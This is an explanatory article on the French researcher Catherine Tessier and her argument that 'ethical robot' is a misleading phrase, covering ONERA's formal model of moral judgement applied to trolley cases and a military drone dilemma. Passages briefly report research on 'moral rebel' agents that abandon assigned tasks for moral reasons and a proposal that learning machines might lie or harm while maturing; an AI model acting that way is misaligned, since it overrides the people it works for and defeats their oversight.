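# Catherine Tessier on whether robots can or should be given ethics

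## Who Catherine Tessier is and what she means by ethics

Catherine Tessier is a French researcher in robotics and artificial intelligence at ONERA, the national aerospace laboratory, in Toulouse. She studies how to model ethical reasoning so that a computer can carry out some version of it, and what ethical problems arise when people hand tasks to "autonomous" robots. She has helped build a formal model of moral judgement for machines, yet she also tells audiences that the phrase "ethical robot" is misleading. Whether these two positions are compatible depends on what she means by ethics, a word she uses more narrowly than usual.

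### Career and offices

Tessier trained at two aeronautical engineering schools, ENSICA and SUPAERO, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense*, and is a research director in ONERA's department of information processing and systems. She seems to have come to ethics through a technical problem. Her earlier papers deal with conflicts in a pilot's work, and then with conflicts between a human operator and a robot over which of them is in control. *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, by Gros, Tessier and Pichevin (2012), extended the problem to robots with weapons.

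She is also ONERA's research integrity and research ethics officer, a post ONERA created in 2018. The officer trains staff in good research practice, investigates reports of misconduct and advises colleagues who must submit a project to an ethics committee. The training covers the tensions between the principles, goals and constraints that researchers work under, which is close to her general idea of what ethics is about.

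Tessier first sat on CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research that Allistene, an alliance of French public research bodies, set up in 2012. CNRS News' *Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier*, an author page from those years, credits her with leading CERNA's working group on a doctoral programme in research ethics. She also joined the pilot national committee for digital ethics that followed in December 2019. In May 2024 its parent body, the national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, or CCNE (2024), presented the pilot's permanent successor, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN).

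The new committee went more than a year without members. The Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025) lists Tessier, misspelt "Teissier", as appointed on the research minister's proposal. The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), published five days later, spells her name correctly.

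She still holds that seat and the two ONERA posts, which appear in ERE Occitanie's *Questionnements (éthiques) sur l'intelligence artificielle en santé*, a dossier for public debate that she helped the regional ethics forum prepare around the start of 2026. The Ministère des Armées, on a page updated in 2025, lists her as a member of the defence ethics committee since 2020 and of the committee for legal and ethical risks at Inria, the national computer science institute. It also still lists her on the pilot digital committee, which no longer exists. Her work in the expert group that prepared UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI has ended, according to a short CCNE biography.

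### The texts and talks

Anyone who wants to know Tessier's position has to piece it together from sources of uneven standing. Some are hers alone. In others she is one signature among several, and a committee's recommendations need not match any one member's opinion. The main ones are these:

- 2012: Gros and colleagues on armed robots, which she co-wrote with Florian Gros of ONERA and Thierry Pichevin of the Saint-Cyr military schools.
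- November 2016: Tessier (2016), in *Design and uses of robots*, an article under her name alone in *Techniques de l'ingénieur*, a French reference collection for engineers.
- January 2017: Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), six co-authors including Tessier, who summarise what CERNA had recommended to robotics researchers in 2014.
- May 2017: Tessier (2017), in *Robots et éthique*, her own slides for a workshop in Toulouse on robotics and health.
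- March 2018: Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, a journal article on a formal approach to reasoning that a human observer could consider ethical.
- July 2018: ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), a white paper with thirteen authors. ETHICAA was a project, with money from the French national research agency, in which computer scientists and humanities scholars tried to model ethics in autonomous agents.
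- February 2022: Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022), in *Pour une éthique du numérique*, a collection by members of the pilot committee. Tessier's own chapter warns against loose vocabulary that leads to unfounded promises.
- March 2026: Tessier's *Éthique et intelligence artificielle* (2026), a public talk. The written version is a summary by two listeners, Henri Parlier and Françoise Lafont, so its wording is theirs.

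### Ethics as deliberation

On the 2017 slides, Tessier lists several possible definitions of ethics. Ethics is reflection on human conduct and its underlying values. It means asking questions along the way and deciding case by case. It aims at acting for the best, with a decision that one can support by argument. It leads to recommendations and is not the product of a rule. Tessier then writes that ethical discussion is based on the tension between values, and the rest depends on this idea.

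The first definition is widely shared. Claude Kirchner, who chairs the CCNEN, used almost the same words when the CCNEN presented its members in 2025. But the line about tension considerably narrows what counts as an ethical problem. On this account, someone who has only one value at stake and knows what serves it has a practical problem but hardly an ethical one.

Gros and colleagues had made a similar point in terms of rules. They write that ethics begins where legal or moral rules conflict, or where no rule exists to guide an action. In their example, a soldier ordered to hurt no civilian and to neutralise anyone who is armed meets an armed civilian, so he cannot obey both orders. A third order could rank the first two, but Gros and colleagues doubt that any set of rules will cover every situation. Resolving the conflict takes some weighing of good and evil, and also some creativity, since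 the best solution may be one that neither order mentions. They conclude that it makes no sense to speak of "ethical rules".

Tessier's definition of ethics therefore excludes law, norms and *déontologie*, which here means a professional code of conduct, such as the one doctors follow, rather than the branch of moral philosophy that English speakers call deontology. All three impose rules, whereas ethics, according to the listeners' summary of the 2026 talk, involves questioning rather than prescribing. The summary mentions the European regulation on AI, which bans some systems and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk. On Tessier's view, a company could meet all those requirements and still have to ask whether it ought to build the system.

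In the same talk, she draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur to distinguish ethics from morality. Morality refers to established rules for telling good from evil, while ethics is an open, often collective process of deliberation to find the fairest decision in a given context.

ETHICAA, which has thirteen authors, makes the same distinction in more detail. It concedes that etymology doesn't support the distinction, since the Latin *mores* and the Greek *ethos* meant the same thing, but notes that French usage has since given the two words different meanings. In its account, morality claims to hold for everyone and answers the question "What must I do?", while an ethics belongs to a particular person or group and answers the question "How to live?" It also links the two by drawing on Ricoeur's idea that general imperatives become concrete guides to action only after people have reworked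 them in a particular field, such as medicine, the courts or business.

Parts of the white paper don't fit what Tessier says elsewhere. It quotes the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, for whom ethics is a set of *optional* rules, and ties ethics to desire. Her slides contain neither idea, and the 2012 paper denied that ethics has rules of any kind. The core distinction is stable from 2012 to 2026: morality consists of rules, and ethics is the reasoning people do when rules conflict or no rule applies. The link between ethics and desire is better attributed to the consortium than to her.

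An everyday case from the white paper shows the difference. A machine accompanies people with diabetes, whose doctors have given them strict rules about sugar. When it detects that a patient is about to eat a chocolate, it could warn the patient or alert the doctor at once. If it raises the alarm every time, both will soon find it unbearable. If it overlooks small lapses, it needs a threshold for when to act, because at some point the patient is in danger. The patient's health is at stake, and so is their freedom to live without being reported on. The medical rule clearly forbids the chocolate, but it doesn't cover what anyone should do when a patient is about to eat one. Engineers can program a threshold, which then becomes a rule. Tessier uses "ethics" to mean the argument about where to set that threshold for this patient and whether to move it later.

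### What an autonomous machine does

Tessier borrows the roboticist Jean-Paul Laumond's definition of a robot as an object that moves by means of a computer. An autonomous machine has programs that assess a situation and compute actions without an operator choosing each one. Grinbaum and colleagues give CERNA's fuller definition, in which the machine can operate independently of a human operator or another machine and shows nontrivial behaviour in a complex and changing environment. Its programs interpret sensor data, combine the result with prior knowledge to determine the relevant actions, and compute the time and resources those actions require.

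Tessier's slides show this as a loop. A function she calls situation tracking takes in information about events and the effects of the robot's own actions, and estimates what is going on. A decision function compares that estimate with the goal and, if they differ, computes an action to close the gap. The robot acts, the situation changes, and the cycle starts again. A human operator may hold part of the authority throughout. For instance, a drone can navigate by itself while a person interprets the pictures from its camera.

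A machine can go wrong well before any question of values arises, because its tracking function may fail to distinguish two situations that look alike. If it acts only on its own reading of the situation, it acts on that mistake. Tessier asks whether the models that evaluate a situation are valid and which values they contain. She also asks what a "good" decision is supposed to be for the decision function.

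Philosophers mean something else by "autonomy". For Kant, an autonomous being gives itself its own laws. Gros and colleagues write that a robot has autonomy of means but not of ends, which means that it finds ways to reach goals its operators have set. They doubt that anyone should want more than this from a robot on a battlefield, since control over its goals is one of the main reasons for using it. ETHICAA goes further and calls "autonomous" a misuse of language, because the word is being used to describe automatism. Such a machine executes code that programmers have written, even if it seems to decide for itself.

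Tessier's own wording is careful on this point. The 2016 abstract refers to robots with "decision-computing capabilities", and the slides put the verb in "takes decisions" in quotation marks. By 2026, if the summary is accurate, she was telling her audience that the expression "autonomous vehicles" is itself anthropomorphic.

### Three meanings of "ethics and robots"

The 2016 article in *Techniques de l'ingénieur* distinguishes three things that people may mean when they put "ethics" and "robot" together. Tessier says there that she aims to raise questions, not to judge what robotics should or should not do, which is consistent with her definition. The slides from six months later keep this division and supply most of the examples.

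By ethics, people may mean reflection on research and design. Researchers then reflect on what it involves to imagine and build a robot with a certain feature. If a robot resembles a living being, is the resemblance relevant, or needed at all? If it simulates emotions, how will its makers let people know that it feels none? For an exoskeleton, a robotic frame that a person wears, Tessier asks whether the wearer can stop using it without lasting harm.

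They may instead mean reflection on uses, and on the place of robots in society. The uses she lists include watching over a private home, firing a weapon, keeping an old person company and standing in for someone at a meeting. She sets two maxims side by side. The physicist Dennis Gabor held in 1964 that whatever is technically feasible will happen, whether people judge it morally good or bad. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, answered in effect fifty years later that society need not permit everything that becomes technically possible. Human cloning, an example from the 2026 talk, supports the court's view because the international community largely rejects it even though it is technically conceivable. Questions about design and use also need separate answers, because the same device can serve very different ends. ETHICAA gives the example of an exoskeleton, which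 has quite different consequences in rehabilitation and in military service.

The remaining meaning is the technical one of giving a robot behaviour that people would regard as ethical. This wording leaves open whether the robot itself has any ethics. The 2016 article gives the example of a utilitarian framework, in which the robot would maximise the positive consequences of its actions for its surroundings. The slides use three cases to explain why anyone would attempt this: a medical monitoring robot receives several alarms at once and has to put some patients first, a driverless car cannot avoid an accident and has to choose between victims, and an armed robot has its target in the middle of a crowd. Tessier writes that no option is optimal in these cases and that there are arguments for and against each option. The machine will still do something, and somebody has to program what it does.

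The question of whether robots can or should have ethics is about this technical project. Tessier has worked on it, most visibly in the 2018 formal model with Vincent Bonnemains and Claire Saurel. The year before, she had publicly questioned it, asking how to formalise notions that do not belong to the hard sciences, how to find the subjective part, including simplifications, biases and unstated assumptions, and whether the machine can explain the reasoning that led to its decision. She advises those who try anyway to accompany the work with ethical reflection, and recommends thought experiments, such as the runaway trolley, as a way to start it.

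## A formal model of moral judgement and the drone dilemma

Tessier's most developed attempt at this technical project is the 2018 formal model. A formal model is a small set of exactly defined concepts and relations from which a computer can derive results. Bonnemains and colleagues want a program that can take a description of an ethical dilemma and compute which decisions are acceptable, with an explanation of each verdict. They define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which every available decision overrides some moral principle. One use they have in mind is shared authority, where a machine and a human operator divide the decisions. The machine could show the operator arguments for and against each option, including some the operator had not considered.

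They formalise several established ways of judging a decision and apply them side by side to the same case. They could instead have given the machine a list of moral rules or had it learn from examples of human conduct, but they object that rules can conflict and that a machine that learns from people may learn their misconduct. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, a 2016 workshop paper by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, presents an earlier version and works through some simpler cases.

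### From a decision to its consequences

The model's smallest unit is a fact, a variable with two opposed values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead". A world state is a list of facts. A decision is the agent's choice to act, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. The function Event links each decision to the event that follows. The function Consequence takes that event and the initial state and returns a new state, with the same facts but some values changed.

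The footbridge case, a variant of the trolley problem, illustrates the model. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and the agent stands on a bridge next to a man heavy enough to stop it. In the initial state, all six are alive. The decision "push the man" leads to the event "trolley hits the man", and the consequence is a state in which he is dead and the five are alive. The decision "do nothing" leads to the event "trolley hits five people", and the consequence is a state in which the five are dead and he is alive. Because the model separates events from decisions, it can represent an agent that merely lets something happen.

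The designer then labels the facts in each resulting state as positive or negative. The program uses these labels and some further inputs to compute a verdict under each ethical framework, a general way of judging decisions, such as by their consequences or nature. A decision is judged acceptable if it violates none of the framework's principles, unacceptable if it violates at least one, and undetermined if the program cannot establish either.

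### The three frameworks

Under the utilitarian framework, only consequences count. One decision is better than another if its positive facts are preferable to the other's (the "better good") and its negative facts are also preferable to the other's (the "lesser evil"). The better decision is then acceptable and the other unacceptable. If neither is better on both counts, both are undetermined. With more than two options, a decision must be better than all the others to be acceptable.

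In the deontological framework, the designer marks each decision as good, neutral or bad in itself, regardless of its consequences. Good ranks above neutral and neutral above bad, and any decision that is at least neutral is acceptable.

The Doctrine of Double Effect combines elements of both. It is the rule that one may accept a harmful side effect if the act is not bad, the harm is not a means or an end, and the harm is proportionate. In the model, a decision has to pass three tests:

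- The deontological rule: the decision is good or neutral in itself.
- The collateral damage rule: no negative fact is an end, or a means to a positive fact. The model writes "means" as a causal relation, in which the occurrence of one fact brings about the other in all possible futures.
- The proportionality rule: the negative facts are proportionate to the positive ones, so that their importance is lower than, or close to, that of the benefits.

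Bonnemains and colleagues include the Doctrine because it can separate some decisions that the other frameworks cannot, and because the laws of war use it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give a further reason for programming it, citing a study in which many people's choices in moral dilemmas fitted the Doctrine, whatever their ethical persuasion. Bonnemains and colleagues leave out virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character, arguing that an agent has to respect a virtue over time and that one generous act does not make anyone generous.

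The trolley cases show how the frameworks' verdicts differ. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original problem in 1967, in a discussion of abortion and double effect, as LaCroix recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). In that version, the agent can move a switch to send the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. The 2016 paper marks both moving the switch and doing nothing as neutral, so both are acceptable to a deontologist. Moving the switch is also acceptable to a utilitarian, since it saves more lives, and under the Doctrine, since the one death is proportionate and is not what saves the five. Doing nothing is unacceptable under both utilitarianism and the Doctrine.

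The numbers are the same in the footbridge case, so the utilitarian verdicts are too. But Bonnemains and colleagues mark pushing the man as bad, and his death is now the means of saving the five. Pushing him therefore fails the deontological rule and the collateral damage rule, though it passes the proportionality rule. Doing nothing still fails the proportionality rule, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. Neither option is therefore acceptable under the Doctrine as they model it.

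### Comparing sets of facts

Most decisions have several good and bad results, and a preference between two single facts doesn't settle how to compare two sets. For this the model needs an aggregation criterion, a rule for turning comparisons between single facts into comparisons between sets. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two. When the program tests proportionality, they work as follows:

- EachForOne: every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit.
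- OneForEach: for every benefit, there must be at least one harm that is proportionate to it.

The same two criteria extend the utilitarian preference between facts, with "preferable to" in place of "proportionate to".

The 2016 paper called them "democratic" and "elitist" and explained them with the example of a boy called Sam who wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He thinks the candy is worth the guilt but not the punishment. EachForOne fails because the punishment is not proportionate to anything he gains. OneForEach succeeds because the guilt is proportionate to the candy, which is the only benefit, and the punishment is not counted.

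How lenient OneForEach is depends on the case. It is easier to satisfy when a decision has one benefit and several harms, as with Sam, but harder when a decision has one harm and several benefits, because each benefit needs a harm proportionate to it. The drone case includes a decision of the second kind.

### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues designed the drone dilemma as a thought experiment. In a war, an enemy missile launcher is programmed to target a strategic ammunition factory, and an allied drone is assigned to destroy the launcher. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone, so the launcher survives and will probably target the factory. Or the drone can destroy the launcher and protect the factory, while the missile hits the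 shed and harms the civilians.

Four facts describe the situation: whether the humans are safe, whether the drone is undamaged, whether it has reached its goal, and whether the factory is out of danger. If the drone interposes itself, the one positive fact is that the humans are safe, and there are three negative facts: the drone destroyed, the goal not reached and the factory under threat. If it pursues its goal, the one negative fact is harm to humans, and the other three facts are positive. The program then gives these verdicts:

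| Decision | Utilitarian, lives and goods not ranked | Utilitarian, lives ranked above goods | Deontological | Doctrine of Double Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpose itself | Undetermined | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Pursue goal | Undetermined | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable with EachForOne, unacceptable with OneForEach |

The utilitarian columns differ because the dilemma sets human beings against property, without specifying the number of civilians or the value of the factory. If lives and goods belong to "fields" that cannot be compared, neither set of facts is preferable and both decisions are undetermined. To reach a judgement, the designer has to rank the fields. If lives rank above goods, the safety of the humans is preferable to each of the three benefits of pursuing the goal, and each of the three losses from interposing is preferable to harm to humans.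 Interposing then meets both utilitarian conditions, whichever aggregation criterion the designer picks.

For the deontological framework, Bonnemains and colleagues assume that both decisions are good in this context. Both are therefore acceptable, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

Under the Doctrine, interposing passes the deontological rule for the same reason. It passes the proportionality rule under either criterion, because the designers assume that each of the three losses is proportionate to keeping humans safe. It fails the collateral damage rule because the drone's destruction, which counts as a negative fact in the model, is what protects the civilians.

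Pursuing the goal also passes the deontological rule and the collateral damage rule, the latter because the harm to the civilians does not contribute to the drone's survival, the launcher's destruction or the factory's safety. The designers assume that harm to humans is proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone undamaged. The decision therefore passes the EachForOne version of the proportionality rule, which requires the single harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, but fails the OneForEach version, which requires it to be proportionate to every benefit, including the drone's survival.

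With EachForOne, the drone may let civilians come to harm for the sake of a factory but may not sacrifice itself to protect them. This seems backwards. Bonnemains and colleagues notice part of the problem when they point out that the Doctrine forbids self-sacrifice and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

Others have amended the Doctrine for this reason. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a version in which an agent may use bad effects as a means if it knows that they fall only on itself. This may not help the drone. Interposing destroys the drone but also leaves the factory exposed, so the exception applies only if its condition is read as limited to harms that serve as means.

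### What happens when one input changes

Bonnemains and colleagues do not work out the following variations. They are calculations that apply the paper's rules to altered inputs.

If the designer no longer counts the drone's destruction as a negative fact, perhaps because a drone is only equipment, then no negative fact serves as a means to the civilians' safety. The two remaining losses are still proportionate to that safety under both criteria, so interposing becomes acceptable under the Doctrine.

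If that label is restored and the designer instead marks "pursue goal" as bad, on the view that deciding to leave civilians in a missile's path is wrong in itself, pursuing the goal becomes unacceptable to a deontologist. It also fails the Doctrine's deontological rule, so the choice of aggregation criterion no longer matters.

If the designer changes both labels and ranks lives above goods, interposing is acceptable and pursuing the goal is unacceptable under all three frameworks, even though the events in the story are the same.

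One can also drop the assumption that harm to civilians is proportionate to saving the factory. The paper does not treat that harm as proportionate to anything else, so pursuing the goal then fails under both criteria. With the original labels, the drone, like the agent on the footbridge, then has no option that is acceptable under the Doctrine.

This assumption fits badly with the paper's utilitarian calculation, in which any harm to a human is worse than any loss of goods. The Doctrine's calculation gives harm to humans an importance no greater than, or close to, that of a factory's safety. The two do not formally contradict each other, because preference and proportionality are separate relations that the model does not connect. But it is hard to see how one designer could sincerely hold both, and a program that combined the verdicts would be combining two different valuations of the same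 civilians.

If the drone pursues its goal, the missile destroys the supply shed, but the shed is not among the four facts. Suppose the designer adds its loss as a second harm, and judges that harm proportionate both to the drone's survival and to reaching the goal. Every benefit then has a matching harm, with the loss of the shed matched to the drone's survival and the goal, and the injured civilians matched to the factory. Pursuing the goal now passes OneForEach, which it failed before, because it does more damage. This seems a serious defect in a test of proportionality, and the candy example already suggested it.

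### The choices behind the verdicts

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the designer, and they list many subjective choices. People choose and calibrate the sensors, decide how to interpret the data, and select the few facts they think matter. Calling a fact positive or negative is a value judgement, which may change in a military setting. Calling a decision good or bad is also a value judgement. Reporting a criminal would probably be judged differently from reporting someone in 1945, they write, and it is unclear whether an agent that watches one person lie to another does wrong by staying silent.

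The preference orders are subjective too. Ranking fields means that the slightest harm to a person outweighs any loss of property, and Tessier and her colleagues concede that this could lead to questionable conclusions. Proportionality depends on common sense and personal conviction, and no one can fix it once and for all. The aggregation criterion is also a choice, and they say others are possible. Their models of the ethical frameworks are interpretations as well, since philosophers have not agreed on how to apply the frameworks in practice.

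They see this list as partly an achievement, because the formal approach, though it does not remove subjectivity, lets people identify and locate it more precisely than natural language does. The drone case supports them up to a point. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can trace it to a particular label or relation and argue about that, which is usually harder to do with a general appeal to "proportionate force". However, the method exposes only the choices that someone wrote down. No formula in the model shows that the supply shed is missing, so one has to go back to the story to find that out.

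The model makes considerable simplifying assumptions. The agent knows every possible decision and all its effects, and the facts are certain, whereas real effects are often uncertain or unexpected. They assume that all human lives have equal worth, to avoid further ethical questions about comparing them. Because the model doesn't include intentions, they stipulate that the agent never wishes for harm. They also stipulate that it is responsible for its own decisions. They don't explain how to establish the orders of preference, except to say that people would have to set some and a machine could perhaps learn others.

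They also assume that something has already recognised the situation as a dilemma. ETHICAA addressed this problem in its white paper, proposing that a situation is a dilemma if every decision is unsatisfactory, either because at least one of its consequences is negative or because the decision is bad in itself. A program could check this, but only against the facts it has, so if it misses a negative consequence it may miss the dilemma. The same situation can also be a dilemma for one agent and not for another.

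LaCroix makes the more basic objection that it is a category mistake to treat a dilemma as a benchmark for whether a machine acts ethically, and cites the 2018 paper among the examples. A dilemma has no right answer by design, and philosophers vary its details to find out what drives people's intuitions. The objection seems right about benchmarks, but it doesn't apply very well to the ONERA team. They say that such cases have no truly right answer, and they never score their program against one. They use dilemmas to find out where the frameworks diverge and what a designer has to assume, which is close to the use that LaCroix approves of. The objection does rule out taking the drone table as evidence that a machine with this program would behave well.

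### More than one framework

Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that a single framework is not enough to compute an ethical decision, because each gives no help in some cases. The utilitarian framework may be unable to compare the facts, the deontological framework may approve every option, and the Doctrine rules out self-sacrifice. They recommend considering several frameworks to get the widest possible view of a situation.

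The model does not explain how a machine that has to act should get from several verdicts to one decision. Tessier and her co-authors mention game theory, voting systems and multi-criteria methods as possibilities. Any of these would give the designer another choice to make, since the result of a vote among three frameworks depends on which three are included. More recently, *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) also draws on several ethical theories, but replaces the single verdict with a distribution over them, using 450 cases and 15 finer sub-theories.

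Combining frameworks also leaves out a drone's commitment to its assigned task. In the ONERA model, reaching the goal is only one benefit among others in the field of goods. Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare designs for agents that may abandon an assigned task for moral reasons. Two of their designs share the same utilitarian and deontological foundations, but one also preserves its commitment to the task, and the two behave substantially differently.

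As the team's next step, Tessier and Saurel planned to generate justifications that would make the verdicts meaningful to a designer or an operator. They described this in *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, an ONERA thesis proposal with a 2019 reference number. They thought justifications were most necessary where frameworks disagree about one decision, or where one framework gives the same verdict on several decisions, and both happen in the drone case. The proposal included experiments in which people would act as robot operators.

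## Whether computing a moral judgement amounts to ethics

A machine running the ONERA program would take in a dilemma, apply several ethical frameworks and return verdicts with explanations. Tessier objects to calling such a machine ethical. According to two listeners who summarised her March 2026 talk, she called the phrases "ethical robot" and "ethical artificial intelligence" misleading because ethics applies to what people undertake, not to objects.

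### The argument

The reasoning behind this runs through several of her texts. Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

- Ethics is open deliberation, in which people work out the fairest decision for a particular case.
- A program applies relations that people fixed beforehand or that it extracted from data.
- So "ethical" describes what people do when they design, use or argue about a machine. It does not describe the machine.

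The first premise is her definition of ethics. The second premise fits the 2018 model, in which designers supply every label and preference order. Its part about data fits her descriptions of chatbots.

As it stands, the conclusion follows too easily. If ethics is by definition something people do, no machine could qualify whatever it did, and the second premise is unnecessary. One could equally define chess as a game between two people and conclude that no computer has ever played it. To show anything about machines, the argument has to rest on the openness of deliberation. People who deliberate can notice that they have framed a problem badly and start again with different terms, and the question is whether a program could do that too.

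### Words that suggest a mind

Tessier is concerned partly with what words lead people to believe. In their introduction to the 2022 collection, Germain and colleagues note that people sometimes call digital systems "autonomous" or "intelligent", or credit them with an "ethics" of their own, and that this vocabulary can blur the difference between these systems and living beings. By 2026, according to the listeners' summary, Tessier also counted "learn" and "understand" as anthropomorphic when people apply them to AI. She belongs to the defence ministry's ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, whose collective opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, describes anthropomorphic terms as misleading when people use them for objects or weapon systems.

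Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) make the same complaint about the campaigners' phrase "killer robot" in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, a reply to a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They write that the phrase suggests a machine that intends to kill and is even conscious of intending it, whereas nobody calls a missile that kills someone a "killer missile". They think the phrase manipulates the public and hinders ethical discussion. They would rather ask which functions of a weapon a program performs, such as navigation or target recognition, and how it shares authority with an operator. On this view, attributing an intention to kill to a robot is the same mistake as attributing a conscience to it, so people who fear robots and people who promote them can both make it.

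People also use "ethical" more loosely, though. An ethical investment fund is one whose shares somebody chose using ethical criteria, and its customers know that the fund itself does not deliberate. "Ethical robot" could be shorthand of the same kind. Tessier's best reply is probably that the shorthand is riskier with robots, because they move, react and sometimes talk, which makes people more likely to take it literally.

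A little evidence suggests that people judge robots as moral actors. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bertram Malle and others gave participants a variant of the trolley dilemma. The participants judged the actor's behaviour differently depending on whether the actor was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot. The experiment didn't test whether the phrase "ethical robot" misleads anyone.

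### What the 2018 paper grants

Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether it makes sense for a machine to compute "ethical" behaviour, and answer that certain machines need some kind of ethical reasoning in certain contexts. Besides the car that can't avoid an accident, their examples are a search and rescue robot, which has to help some earthquake victims before others, and a home-care robot, which has to balance its user's privacy against their nursing needs. In each case, any choice means regretting another outcome, and the computation has to take account of ethical considerations as well as the machine's goal and its limits of time and energy.

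The paper's wording can be reconciled with the 2026 talk, which it seems to contradict. The paper puts "choose" in quotation marks when the robot or the car does the choosing, and its stated aim is to compute decisions that a human observer would consider ethical. In the abstract of her 2016 article, reprinted in Éditions T.I.'s *Most significant innovations. ICT and electronics* (2016), Tessier also puts "ethical" in quotation marks when describing computed decisions. If the machine needs a program whose results people can defend, and people do the ethics when they decide what it will compute, then she can build such programs and still reject the label "ethical".

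The vocabulary of the 2018 papers is harder to reconcile with Tessier's current view. The title *Embedded ethics* suggests an object with ethics inside it, and the paper's stated focus is on machines with explicit ethics and on "full moral agents". In the article on killer robots, Ganascia and colleagues describe two principles as crucial to building "an ethical robot soldier", which is almost exactly the phrase Tessier now objects to. Both texts have co-authors, so the wording may not be hers, and she may have become stricter since. But a reader of these papers could reasonably think that she was trying to build an ethical machine.

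If a decision counts as ethical when an observer considers it so, a machine could meet the standard just by being convincing. Bonnemains and colleagues partly guard against this by adding that one must ask on what basis the observer would judge, but they don't specify which bases would be good enough.

### Whether ethics has to be human

The philosopher James Moor gave machine ethics its best-known classification in a 2006 article. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid ethical trouble, but it doesn't reason about ethics. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical categories and uses them to compute what to do. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does. Moor compares the explicit kind with a chess program, which represents the position on the board, has the legal moves built in and calculates a good one. People accept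 that such a program really plays chess. By the same reasoning, a program that represents harms and duties and works out a verdict would be doing ethics, even though it isn't a person.

The ONERA program seems to be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. But the comparison with chess fails on the point Tessier cares about, because chess players agree in advance on the pieces, the moves and what counts as winning, whereas people facing a dilemma have to settle what matters as they go. In the drone case, for example, somebody has to notice that the supply shed is missing from the list of facts. Tessier could therefore accept Moor's category and still hold that the ethics took place earlier, when people described the problem. If so, she and Moor disagree less about what such a machine does than about what to call it.

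Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen pose more of a challenge to her definition, because they treat morality as something a machine can have in part, while on Tessier's account a machine has no ethics at all. In *Moral Machines* (2009), they describe "functional morality" as a middle ground between machines whose conduct is entirely settled by their designers and full moral agents. A machine with functional morality can itself assess and respond to some morally significant features of a situation, to a degree that depends on how independently it works and how sensitive it is to values.

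If one home-care robot turns its camera away when its user undresses and another keeps filming, the difference between them is surely ethical. Tessier can reply that it reflects better and worse work by the designers, which seems right for a simple rule about cameras. That reply is less convincing when a machine responds well to a situation that none of its designers foresaw. The designers still deserve credit for building it, much as teachers deserve credit for a pupil, but this doesn't show that all the ethics was theirs.

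### Whether a program can only apply what it was given

Some programs are more flexible than a list of rules. Bonnemains and colleagues review Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's 2007 work on the conflict between not lying and not letting someone come to harm. He used non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, so a program can treat a justified lie as an exception. Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon, who also start from Ricoeur, rank rules by context. For example, a car on a motorway must normally go at 80 km/h or more, but on black ice it must not exceed 30 km/h. The ONERA team object that someone has to model every exception in advance, that ranking norms doesn't resolve a dilemma, and that Mermet and Simon assume there is always a norm to rank. This supports the second premise, since the designers decide how flexible the program can be.

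Programs that learn are a harder case for it. MedEthEx, a medical adviser by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague, weighs three duties: protecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and promoting the patient's welfare. It learns from earlier cases which duty matters more when they conflict. GenEth, a later system by the Andersons, can discard obsolete duties and perhaps form ethical concepts its designers had not thought of.

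Bonnemains and colleagues object that GenEth's method draws a universal rule from examples, which is not always desirable when so much depends on context. They doubt that any such method could find the "right law" for the footbridge case.

They also discuss Christopher Santos-Lang, who argued in 2002 that people cannot teach machines ethics because people are still learning it. He thought that machines should learn alone, which might also keep out their designers' biases. He recognised that a machine may temporarily do the opposite of what it is for if that helps it learn faster. The ONERA team put this more bluntly, saying that it might rob, lie and kill on the way to becoming an ethical paragon. Santos-Lang proposed limiting the machines' power while they are immature, as people do with children.

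These are good reasons not to trust a machine that has learned its ethics, but they don't show that it has none, because people also generalise badly and learn from bad examples. A program that can replace its own concepts no longer just applies relations that someone fixed beforehand. Defenders of the premise would have to appeal to the learning procedure, which people did fix, and explain why that matters.

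In a separate argument, David Doat, a philosopher at the Université Catholique de Lille, compares moral and legal codes to the still images of a film, and ethics to the film's movement (*Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?*, 2024). Ethics in this sense is a human power to interpret norms, sometimes break them, and create new ones. He writes that building an AI capable of ethical reasoning would require finding the rules that govern this power and turning them into algorithms, but he thinks there are probably no such rules. Mathematicians know invention well but have no mathematical theory of it, and ethicists likewise find nothing constant in how people arrive at new answers to conflicts of values. He concludes that ethical judgement is singular and unpredictable, and that it resists formalisation.

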